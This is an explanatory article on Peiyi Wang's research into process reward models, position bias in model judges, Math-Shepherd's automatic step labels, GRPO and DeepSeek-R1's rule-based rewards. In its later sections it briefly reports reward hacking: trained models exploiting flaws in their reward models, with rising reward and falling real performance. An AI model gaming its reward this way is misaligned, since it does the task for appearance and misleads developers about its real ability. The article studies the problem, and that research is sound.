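# Peiyi Wang on automatic process supervision and process reward models

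## Peiyi Wang's early work on judging model answers, 2023

Peiyi Wang studies how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to reason. Wang trained at Peking University and later joined the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Wang is the first author of *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues, 2023), which describes a way to train a model that scores each step of a mathematical solution without any human grading the steps. Feedback is a recurring subject in Wang's papers. A model in training gets better at whatever raises its score, so its developers have to decide whether to score only the final result or also the steps that lead to it.

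The title page of *Math-Shepherd* lists Wang at Peking University's National Key Laboratory for Multimedia Information Processing and says Wang did the work as an intern at DeepSeek. Zhifang Sui of the same laboratory is the last author, usually the head of the group, on *Math-Shepherd* and two other papers that Wang led in 2023. The name Peiyi Wang is common, but all three papers give the same e-mail address. Wang's earlier papers with Sui are about extracting information from text, and one from 2021 already deals with bias, in systems that classify the events a text mentions. A 2025 paper on DeepSeek-GRM, a judge model that writes a critique before it gives a score, lists Wang's affiliation as DeepSeek. In 2026 the company still listed a Peiyi Wang among its research and engineering staff, along with three of the *Math-Shepherd* authors (Damai Dai, Deli Chen and Zhihong Shao), so this is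 almost certainly the same person. Wang seems to have given no public interview and made no personal statement on AI safety. Wang's views are visible only through co-written papers, and outsiders mostly cannot tell who contributed which idea.

### Outcome and process supervision

A reward model is a model trained to score another model's output. Developers use the scores in reinforcement learning, where they train the other model to produce higher-scoring output. They can also use them once that model is finished, through best-of-N selection, which means sampling N answers to a question and keeping the one with the highest score.

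Outcome supervision means feedback on the final answer only, and a model that learns to give it is an outcome reward model, or ORM. Process supervision means feedback on each step of the reasoning, and its counterpart is a process reward model, or PRM. The two have almost the same mathematics. An ORM produces one number r between 0 and 1 for a whole solution, and training minimises the cross-entropy

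−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)],

where y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. A PRM produces one such number for every step, and its loss adds up the same expression over the steps, each with its own label y.

Outcome supervision and process supervision label solutions differently. Suppose that Ana buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note, and a model is asked for her change. It writes "4 × 3 = 14; 20 − 14 = 8". Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel and the answer is right. Outcome supervision labels the whole solution 1, while process supervision labels each step 0. Outcome labels for mathematics take almost no work, since a program can compare each sampled answer with the known one, but step labels need a reader who can follow the argument. *Math-Shepherd* cites earlier evidence that ORMs train well despite solutions that reach the right answer by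 luck.

Two papers had compared process and outcome supervision before Wang took up the question. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that the two gave similar accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Hunter Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found process supervision clearly better on MATH, a set of much harder competition problems. The findings need not conflict. *Math-Shepherd* suggests that a verdict on the whole solution loses less information on grade-school problems because they take fewer steps. Lightman and colleagues, however, relied on PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels that people had given to individual steps, and such labels need skilled annotators.

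Lightman and colleagues also had a safety reason for preferring process supervision. Outcome supervision gives full reward to any chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer) that ends in the correct answer, even if a person would reject the reasoning. Process supervision rewards only steps that a person has read and endorsed, so training pushes the model toward reasoning that humans can follow and approve. This argument depends on people writing the labels. Math-Shepherd keeps the step-level reward but removes the human reader, and counts a step as good if continuations from it reach the correct answer. Such a reward can improve accuracy just as well, but no person has endorsed the reasoning.

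### Position bias in model judges

Unlike mathematics, open-ended chat has no answer keys, and by early 2023 many researchers had begun asking a strong model such as GPT-4 to judge which of two answers was better. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether the verdict depends on which answer comes first.

On the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark, Wang and coauthors compared the answers of Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, with those of ChatGPT and of Alpaca-13B, a weaker open model. GPT-4 and ChatGPT, acting as judges, scored each answer from 1 to 10. They used a common prompt that already included an instruction not to let the order of the answers affect the judgment. Each judge saw every pair twice, once in each order. The conflict rate is the share of questions on which the verdict (win, tie or loss) changed with the order.

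| Judge | Vicuna-13B against | Vicuna wins when shown first | Vicuna wins when shown second | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

GPT-4 tended to favor the first answer, while ChatGPT tended to favor the second. When ChatGPT compared its own answers with Vicuna's on 80 questions, Vicuna won 2 when its answers came first and 66 when they came second. Changing the order was therefore enough to make either model look better.

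This fault, known as position bias, was worst when the two answers were close in quality. Swapping the answers often changed the verdict when GPT-4's scores for them differed by a point or less, but the verdict mostly held when the scores differed by three or more. This is a problem for developers, who most need a judge when the answers are close.

Wang and colleagues proposed three corrections. The first makes the judge write its explanation before its scores. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation written after the scores cannot influence them. They also sampled several evaluations, usually three, and averaged the scores. This change alone cut ChatGPT's conflict rate in the Vicuna contest from 82.5% to 35.0%.

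The second correction runs the comparison in both orders and averages the scores. With k samples per order, an answer's final score is the sum of its k scores from the first position and its k scores from the second, divided by 2k. Take k = 1 and two answers, X and Y. With X first, the judge gives X 8 and Y 7, so X wins. With Y first, it gives Y 9 and X 6, so Y wins. The averages are 7 for X and 8 for Y, so Y is the better answer. Here the first position adds two points to either answer's score, which is enough to reverse the real gap of one point. Averaging gives each answer half of that bonus, so it cancels out, though the cancellation is exact only if the bonus is the same for both answers. If the judge scores only by position, the answers tie, which favors neither but doesn't show which is better.

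The third correction has human annotators decide the fifth of the questions on which a judge's 2k verdicts disagree most, because those questions are probably hard for the judge. Wang and colleagues measured the disagreement by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of verdicts for each outcome (win, tie or loss). Six identical verdicts give an entropy of 0, and three wins and three losses give log 2, or about 0.69.

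To test the corrections, three of the authors labelled the 80 Vicuna–ChatGPT pairs by hand and used their majority vote as the answer key. GPT-4's agreement with the key rose from 52.7% with the ordinary prompt to 62.5% with the first two corrections, and ChatGPT's rose from 44.4% to 58.7%. Adding human help on a fifth of the questions raised agreement to 73.8% for GPT-4 and 71.3% for ChatGPT. Individual human annotators agreed with the key 71.7% of the time on average.

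The comparison with humans slightly overstates the accuracy of both the annotators and the combined system. Each annotator's own vote is part of the majority that forms the key. The same three annotators also appear to settle the flagged questions by majority, and if so, the combined system is right on those 16 questions by construction. The evidence that swapping helps more than repetition alone is also weaker than the main result. At equal cost, three samples in each order beat six samples without swapping by 1.6 points for GPT-4, which is little more than one question out of 80. The evidence for the bias itself is strong, because 66 of the 80 verdicts changed, far more than noise could explain.

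The study concerned evaluation, but developers also train models on such judgments, and then a judge's bias becomes an error in the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes a safeguard. To build a reward model for helpfulness, the developers had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers to questions outside mathematics and coding. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order each time. The developers averaged the four judgments and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than one point, which left 66,000. The report gives position bias as the reason for the random order. It does not connect this step to Wang or the 2023 study, and the problem was widely known in the field by then.

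Random ordering corrects the bias less thoroughly than strict swapping. If the four choices are independent, one pair in eight gets the same order all four times, so the bias cancels over the whole dataset but not within every pair. The one-point threshold should help because it removes close pairs, where Wang and colleagues found that order mattered most.

Position bias persists, but it varies considerably between judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first-shown answer won most judgments on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini, an imbalance that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.024). With GPT-4.1-mini it won on 17 of 29, which is consistent with no overall bias. Both are small, older models. *With a Grain of SALT* (2024), in a version that uses DeepSeek-R1 as judge, found that the judge's rankings stayed largely stable when the order changed, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.70 and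 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The experimenters still ran every pair twice in each order.

### How fine-tuned models score their own answers

Four months after the paper on judges, much the same group studied how a model scores its own reasoning. In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) began with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to make one reference solution to each question more probable. Most questions have several good solutions, but ordinary fine-tuning treats every text other than the reference as equally undesirable, whether it is right or wrong.

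A language model assigns a probability to any text, so it can be used to score solutions it did not generate. Wang and colleagues defined the score s of a solution as the average log-probability of its tokens (words or pieces of words), given the question and the preceding tokens. They fine-tuned four of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. For every training question they then sampled three solutions that reached the correct answer and three that did not, and compared the scores in all nine pairs. The correct solution scored higher in 68% to 73% of pairs on GSM8K and about 62% on ECQA, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the models had already trained on these questions. Wang and colleagues call this failure to reliably score correct solutions higher "assessment misalignment".

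They also noticed that models that solved more problems were better at this scoring, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.98, and took this as a hint that better scoring would improve reasoning. This evidence is weak because each correlation is based on four models, and on ECQA the four differ in scoring accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Their remedy, alignment fine-tuning, starts from a fine-tuned model, samples several solutions per training question (six in the main experiments) and sorts them by whether the final answer is correct. Training then adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

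L = log[1 + Σ exp(sₙ − sₚ)],

where the sum runs over all pairs of a correct solution with score sₚ and a wrong one with score sₙ. If a wrong solution scores −0.3 and a correct one −0.5, that pair contributes exp(0.2), or 1.22. With the scores reversed it contributes exp(−0.2), or 0.82. The loss therefore falls as correct solutions move above wrong ones.

Training can reduce this loss by raising the probability of correct solutions or by lowering that of wrong ones. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two, nothing limits how far the probability of wrong solutions can fall. But those solutions came from a competent model, so most of their text is fluent and many of their steps are sound. A model that learns to assign them very low probability therefore unlearns much that it needs.

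An experiment with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA shows how severe this can be. On a separate version of the GSM8K training data with ranked solutions, ordinary fine-tuning reached only 20.8% accuracy. Adding the new loss without a limit raised the model's scoring accuracy from 68.7% to 88.9% but lowered its problem-solving accuracy to 7.0%. Two ranking losses from other groups, RRHF and PRO, also lowered problem-solving accuracy, to 7.5% and 18.7%. With a limit, all three methods solved between 25% and 27% of the problems, though their scoring accuracy was lower, around 80%. The model with the highest scoring accuracy solved the fewest problems, so despite the correlation in the pilot experiment, better scoring alone does not guarantee better problem solving.

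Wang and colleagues tried two limits. The simpler one, the detached constraint, treats the wrong solutions' scores as fixed numbers during the update, so training can only raise the correct ones. The boundary constraint lets wrong solutions' scores fall, but only to a floor B, which lies a margin β below the lowest correct score. For each pair of a wrong solution with score sₙ and a correct one with score sₚ, it adds a term exp(T − sₙ). The net push on the wrong solution's score is exp(T − sₙ) − exp(sₙ − sₚ), which is positive when sₙ is below (T + sₚ)/2. Setting T to 2B − sₚ puts that turning point exactly at B. If the lowest correct score is −0.4 and β is 0.2, the floor is −0.6, so a wrong solution at −0.5 still moves down and one at −0.9 moves back up. The margin needs tuning because accuracy drops when it is too small or too large.

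Across GSM8K, ECQA and AQUA (algebra questions), the method raised average accuracy by 1.9 to 2.6 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the model and the constraint. The largest LLaMA in the study rose from 47.3% to 51.0% on GSM8K. The authors did not test models above 13 billion parameters because they lacked the resources.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simpler method that another group published at about the same time, did nearly as well. It adds the sampled correct solutions to the training data and discards the wrong ones. The better of Wang's two variants beat it by only 0.1 to 0.6 points on average, and the other variant fell slightly behind it on two of the four models. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from showing the model more than one correct solution, and little from the wrong solutions. One likely reason is that the labels are coarse. Despite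 the word "alignment" in the paper's title, Wang's method is outcome supervision. A solution with five sound steps and one mistake is labeled wrong as a whole, and the loss does not distinguish the mistake from the sound steps.

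## Math-Shepherd: labelling reasoning steps without human annotators

Wang's alignment fine-tuning labelled whole solutions by checking their final answers. *Math-Shepherd*, which followed three months later, uses the same check to label every step. It defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To estimate this, a model finishes the solution from that step several times, and a program counts how often it reaches the known answer. The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to evaluate a position by playing it out many times.

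### From sampled completions to step labels

Wang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the GSM8K and MATH training questions and sampled 15 solutions per question from each model. After removing duplicates, they had about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They split each solution into steps. For every step, they gave a second model, the completer, the question and the solution up to that point, and it generated N = 8 continuations. The final answers of these continuations are a₁ to a_N, and the known answer is a\*. Wang and colleagues compute the step's label y from these answers in two ways.

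Hard estimation: y = 1 if aⱼ = a\* for at least one j, and y = 0 otherwise.

Soft estimation: y = (number of j with aⱼ = a\*) / N.

If 3 of 8 continuations are right, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. The reward model then learns to predict the labels by minimizing the PRM loss given earlier. For this step, the loss is lowest at a score of 1 with the hard label and at 0.375 with the soft one. Both kinds of label produced about equally good reward models. Math-Shepherd uses hard labels because training is then ordinary next-token prediction, with one special token for "has potential" and another for "no potential".

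Math-Shepherd ranks whole solutions by their lowest step score. A solution whose steps score 0.99, 0.53 and 0.38 gets 0.38, so a single bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

Hard estimation can label a flawed step as correct, and more sampling makes this more likely. Suppose a step contains a mistake and each continuation has a 0.1 chance of recovering from it. With N = 4, at least one continuation recovers with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, so the flawed step gets a label of 1 in 34% of cases. With N = 8, the figure is 57%. Fewer samples make the opposite error more likely. If a step is sound but the problem is so hard that the completer succeeds only one time in five, all continuations fail and the step gets a label of 0 in 41% of cases at N = 4 and 17% at N = 8.

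### Results with the automatic labels

Wang and colleagues tested the reward model in reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. PPO with an outcome reward model (ORM) gives one reward at the end of an answer, while their version gives one after every step. The table shows the language model's accuracy, in percent, when it gives a single answer to each question.

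| Model and test | Before | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | PPO with ORM | Step-by-step PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 79.0 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6 | 29.9 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 68.5 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2 | 19.9 | 20.8 | 21.6 |

Step rewards beat the ORM in every row, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. But reinforcement learning with the ORM alone produced 61% to 67% of the total gain, and the step scores added the rest.

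The reward model also picked correct answers more often than an ORM or a majority vote. Given 256 solutions per problem from LLaMA2-70B, it chose a correct one for 44.5% of the problems in MATH500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH test set, compared with 40.4% for the ORM and 39.4% for the majority vote. Adding up the scores of all solutions that shared an answer, then choosing the answer with the highest total, raised the figure to 45.2%. With solutions from two other models, the reward model alone beat the ORM by 2.3 and 1.7 points.

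The advantage shrank when the generator improved. After step-by-step PPO, a majority vote over Mistral-7B's solutions reached 42.3% on MATH500, while selection by the reward model reached 41.1%. The paper attributes this to the original reward model being too weak to supervise the stronger generator.

On MATH, the automatic labels even outperform PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Wang and colleagues give two reasons other than label accuracy. Their dataset is four times larger, and the human labels are for solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those the reward model had to rank here. They concede that this mismatch may make the comparison invalid and that the effect of noise in their own labels is "still undetermined".

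Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand, and hard estimation matched their labels 86% of the time with LLaMA2-70B as the completer and N = 4. With so few steps, the margin of error is about five points either way. Agreement fell at larger N, as expected from the arithmetic above. The dataset itself was labelled with a much smaller completer, LLemma-7B, and N = 8, and most of its solutions are to the harder MATH questions, so the 86% often quoted as its accuracy may not apply to it.

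Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. They compared hard labels from seven completers with the human labels in the PRM800K test set and found lower agreement, from 61% to 67%. *Math-Shepherd* had reported that larger completers give better labels, but in this check a general model with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse than a mathematical one with 1.5 billion.

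Math-Shepherd lists cost as the other limitation. If a solution has six steps on average, 440,000 solutions need about 21 million continuations. Wang and coauthors still judged this far cheaper than paying people to label the steps.

### A step's correctness and its chance of success

Unlimited sampling would not remove the main problem with the soft label, which is that it depends on the model that finishes the solution. As N grows, the label approaches the probability that this particular completer reaches the right answer from this point, whereas the correctness of the step depends only on the question and the reasoning so far. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a PRM should judge the current step, but that a model trained on Monte Carlo labels is closer to a value model in reinforcement learning,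 which predicts future success.

In the earlier example, two wrong steps give Ana the right change: "4 × 3 = 14; 20 − 14 = 8". Under Monte Carlo labelling, the second step always gets a 1 because the solution already ends in the right answer. The first step gets a 1 if any of the eight continuations reaches 8, whether by chance or by correcting the mistake. Math-Shepherd thus labels each step using final answers, so a high label does not guarantee that the reasoning is correct.

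An example that *Math-Shepherd* uses to show the reward model's strength also illustrates this weakness. An exam question describes an arithmetic sequence that starts at 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The reward model scored a solution with the correct final answer, −18, above one that ended in −8, while the ORM did the reverse. But the reward model also gave 0.85 to the correct solution's second step, which, as printed, contains an error. It gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d, where d is the difference between neighbouring terms, when the correct sum is 108 + 15d. The error doesn't affect the final answer, because equal sums mean that the seventh term is zero whatever the first six add up to.

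### The Qwen team's test on ProcessBench

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, had used the Math-Shepherd method for their own reward model and were disappointed with the result. To find out why, they fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of step labels. Two sets came from Monte Carlo estimation, the third came from a larger language model that judged each solution's steps, and the fourth was PRM800K.

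They measured the results on ProcessBench, a collection of model-written solutions to problems from four sources, ranging in difficulty from GSM8K to olympiad level. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution or marked the solution as error-free, and a reward model has to do the same. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one, so a model that approves everything scores zero.

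| Step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best ProcessBench score with the least data, and they led by a wide margin even on the olympiad-level sets, although they cover only MATH problems. The two middle rows are the fairest comparison because they use identical solutions and differ only in the labels, and there the judge outscored Monte Carlo estimation by 6.4 points. The 28.9 for Math-Shepherd data is harder to interpret because its solutions came from older and weaker models than Qwen's.

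On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sources, the model trained on Math-Shepherd data approved nearly everything. It accepted 95% of the sound solutions but located the first error in only 4% of the flawed ones. The model trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo data found 12% of the errors but accepted only 54% of the sound solutions, compared with 95% for the model trained on the judge's labels. Training data that labels some flawed steps as correct and some sound steps as incorrect could contribute to these results in both ways, though the scores do not show how much each kind of mislabelling matters.

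Best-of-8 selection ranked the methods differently, with Qwen's Monte Carlo labels first and human labels third. The gaps are small, and none of the four models beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. There is also a systematic reason for the different order, because Best-of-N counts a choice as a success whenever the final answer is right. Zhang and colleagues checked solutions by hand and found that many right answers rest on flawed steps, more often on harder problems. A reward model that correctly gives such a solution a low score can lose accuracy as a result, while a more lenient model is not penalized. On the ProcessBench solutions that combine a right answer with a wrong step, the model trained on Math-Shepherd data located 3.8% of the errors and the one trained on human labels located 38.2%.

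The Qwen team also looked at where reward models put their lowest score, which decides the ranking under the minimum rule. For the published Math-Shepherd model and three others, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The team attributes this to developers tuning their models for best-of-N, which favours models that focus on the answer. Training on Monte Carlo labels can also push the lowest score towards the final step. The answer is already fixed at that step, so its label is exactly the outcome label, while an earlier step in a wrong solution can still get a 1 if at least one continuation from it reaches the correct answer.

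This also undermines the minimum rule. At each step, a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels estimates the chance that the solution will reach the correct answer, and its last estimate uses the most information. In the Qwen experiments, ranking solutions by the last score alone worked better for these models than using the minimum or the product, so in practice they were serving as ORMs. For models trained on human or judge labels, the minimum and the product worked better than the last score.

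Monte Carlo labels were still useful when combined with the model judge's labels. For their release, Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions where the two agreed on the location of the first error. In a trial, this filter discarded about 60% of the data, and a model trained on the rest was about as good as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The released 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on about 1.5 million filtered solutions, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. This was far better than the PRM800K model, though the released PRM had more than five times as much training data. It also scored 67.6% in best-of-8, beating majority voting.

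Specialised reward models have improved only slightly on that since. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 75.8 for its own 14-billion-parameter model, which writes an analysis of each step before giving a verdict. In the same table, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model o1-mini scores 87.9 when simply prompted to act as a judge.

### Repairs to automatic labels

One possible fix is to require more than one successful continuation before a step passes, but results got worse as Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold from one in eight to seven in eight. This is surprising, because *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that steps that pass with very few successes act like mislabelled steps and harm training. The likely explanation is that a flawed step on an easy problem and a sound step on a hard one can have the same success rate, so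 no threshold separates them and a strict one rejects too many sound steps.

Xie and colleagues therefore look at how a continuation succeeds. A language model reads each successful one and checks whether it got there by correcting the step in question. If so, the success no longer counts in the step's favour, which keeps flawed steps from passing. To catch sound steps that fail, they train a reward model on the cleaned labels and compare its scores with those labels. Where the two differ by more than a set amount, the score replaces the label, and training starts again. On 128,000 solutions, ordinary hard labels gave a ProcessBench score of 30.4. The first correction raised it to 44.3, but it needs a model to read the reasoning, which Monte Carlo estimation was supposed to make unnecessary. The repeated relabelling raised the score further, to 57.4.

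Sampling noise seems to be a smaller part of the problem. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat 3 successes out of 8 as a result that several underlying success rates could have produced. Their model predicts a probability distribution over that rate, so each score comes with a measure of its reliability. On problems that combine text and images, this improved best-of-16 accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, depending on the model. Detection of wrong steps hardly changed, as one would expect if the labels measure the wrong quantity.

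Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, did not use continuations. They kept the solutions in the Math-Shepherd dataset, deleted the step labels and trained only on whether each final answer was right. For every step t, their model predicts the probability pₜ that the reasoning has gone wrong by then. Its prediction for the whole solution is Σ wₜpₜ, with weights wₜ proportional to exp(pₜ/α), so steps with a higher pₜ count more, to a degree set by the constant α. Training compares only this combined prediction with the outcome, so the model has to learn which steps led to a wrong answer without step labels.

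With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for the same model trained on the Monte Carlo labels. Tuning α on the MATH part of ProcessBench inflated the result somewhat, but the score also roughly doubled on the two hardest parts, which were not used for tuning. So on this dataset, labels from millions of sampled continuations were less useful for finding errors than the outcomes alone. The method still performs worse than reward models trained on human step labels.

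In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) also did without the answer key. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and measure the probability a language model assigns to each sign. A guess that the first error is at step j scores well if the model assigns high probability to plus signs before j and a minus sign at j. The language model scores several solutions together, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. The reward model is trained to make high-scoring guesses. It averages about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 when the same language model judges each solution separately. In best-of-8 selection it reached 60.1%, nearly equal to the published Math-Shepherd model's 60.4%.

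The larger difference appeared in reinforcement learning. Gadetsky and colleagues used their unsupervised reward model to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which reached 82.9% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 80.1% when the reward came from checking the final answer. They also trained a reward model on the same solutions using PRM800K's human labels. Reinforcement learning with that reward model collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations because of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scorer instead of getting better at the task. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B learned to exploit both reward models. The researchers have no full explanation for the difference, but human step labels evidently did not prevent reward hacking.

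## From process rewards in DeepSeekMath to rule-based rewards in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) appeared two months after *Math-Shepherd* and used the same kind of step labels to train a stronger mathematical model with 7 billion parameters. Wang, then still an intern at DeepSeek, was the second author and a core contributor. The paper also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek later used for R1.

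### DeepSeekMath and GRPO

PPO, the algorithm used in the *Math-Shepherd* experiments, trains a separate value model alongside the language model. At each token, the value model predicts how much reward the answer will receive, and PPO reinforces tokens that lead to more reward than predicted. The value model is usually about as large as the language model, and it is hard to train when the only reward comes at the last token.

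GRPO does without the value model. For each question it samples a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G and compares each answer with the others. With outcome rewards, every token in answer i gets the same advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative advantage. A cap limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy.

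With process rewards, a PRM scores every step of every answer. GRPO subtracts the mean of all these scores and divides by their standard deviation, which gives a normalised score r̃ for each step. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the answer:

Aᵢ,ₜ = Σ r̃ᵢ,ⱼ, over all steps j that end at or after token t.

In a group of two answers with step scores (0.9, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.2), the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.29, so the normalised scores are (0.69, 0.34) and (0.69, −1.71). The steps of the first answer get advantages of 1.03 and 0.34, and those of the second get −1.03 and −1.71. Both opening steps scored 0.9, but training discourages the second answer's because of the mistake that came after it. Outcome rewards of 1 and 0 would give every step of the first answer an advantage of 1 and every step of the second −1, so the process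 reward barely changes the advantage of that opening step.

Shao and colleagues used the *Math-Shepherd* method to build the training data for their reward model. They ran GRPO on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 answers to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test whose questions were not used in this training.

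In a separate comparison with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO with process rewards beat GRPO with outcome rewards. Both did better than rejection-sampling fine-tuning, even a version that used fresh answers from the model being trained. However, both GRPO runs took their rewards from a learned model, so the comparison did not test GRPO with the plain check of the final answer that R1 later relied on.

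The DeepSeekMath paper also examines what the training changed, using K sampled answers per question. After training, the majority answer was right more often, but the share of questions with at least one right answer (Pass@K) did not rise. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but it had not learned to solve new ones. The paper suggests that its choice of questions and simple sampling method may be partly responsible, and it compares the finding to the "assessment misalignment" in Wang's 2023 paper.

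In DeepSeekMath, Shao and colleagues still planned to look for efficient ways to build better PRMs, along with reward models that express uncertainty. They also note that reinforcement learning treats its reward as fully reliable, although about 20% of even the human labels in PRM800K are wrong. A reward model also goes out of date as the language model improves. When they retrained theirs on new answers, mixed with 10% of the older data, results improved, mostly in the first round.

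### Rule-based rewards in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* came out in January 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version later that year. Wang, who was first author of *Math-Shepherd*, is one of 18 core contributors on the paper's long author list. *DeepSeek-R1* credits Wang and Daya Guo jointly with showing that reinforcement learning on outcomes alone leads a model to write long chains of thought, and with creating R1-Zero, the experimental model that came before R1. Their experiment made step rewards look unnecessary. Junxiao Song proposed GRPO and introduced rule-based rewards for mathematics, and Wang and Runxin Xu refined GRPO.

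A rule-based reward comes from a fixed check instead of a learned reward model. R1-Zero was trained with two equally weighted rewards of this kind, neither of which assesses the content of the reasoning. The accuracy reward compares the final answer with the known one or, for programming problems, runs the code on test cases. The format reward requires the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags.

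The developers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, and showed it no worked solutions. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each. Leaving the format reward aside, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the formula above gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Correct answers are therefore reinforced more strongly when they are rarer. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

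R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking a majority vote over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew to thousands of tokens, and it checked its work and changed its approach more often.

Model size seems to have mattered. DeepSeek first tried the same approach on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but their AIME results didn't improve meaningfully because the models repeated themselves as their answers got longer. DeepSeekMath had only 7 billion parameters, so the two papers' different conclusions about rewards may be partly due to the models they used.

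Rules work only where a program can check the result, so the developers left mathematical proofs out of the training data. For general requests, they kept two learned reward models, the helpfulness model described earlier and a safety model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. They applied the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one case the paper documents, the reward kept rising during training against the helpfulness model while the language model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

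### DeepSeek's case against process reward models

The R1 paper calls PRMs a reasonable method in its "Unsuccessful Attempts" section, citing *Math-Shepherd* among others, and explains why DeepSeek did not use them.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as a step in general reasoning. This is only a small problem for Math-Shepherd's labelling, since a completer can continue from any point in a text, but it matters more once the scores become rewards. In the two-answer example, suppose the first answer splits its opening step in two and each half scores 0.9. The advantage of its first tokens rises from 1.03 to 1.39 although the reasoning is the same, so a model could learn to write more steps instead of better ones.

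DeepSeek also argues that it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. It says human labelling does not scale and automatic labelling "may not yield satisfactory results". The objection to automatic labelling applies directly to Math-Shepherd, and the Qwen team's experiments, published the same month, support it. Long reasoning makes labelling harder, because a model like R1 often makes a mistake and later goes back to correct it, and it is unclear what label the mistake should get. Longer answers also take more compute to label. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average. If one such answer were split into 100 steps, sampling eight continuations from each step would take about 3.5 million tokens, assuming the continuations averaged half the length of the full answer.

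The last objection is that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it to keep up takes more computing power and complicates training. Math-Shepherd's reward model is as vulnerable to reward hacking as any other, and DeepSeekMath's reward model had already benefited from retraining.

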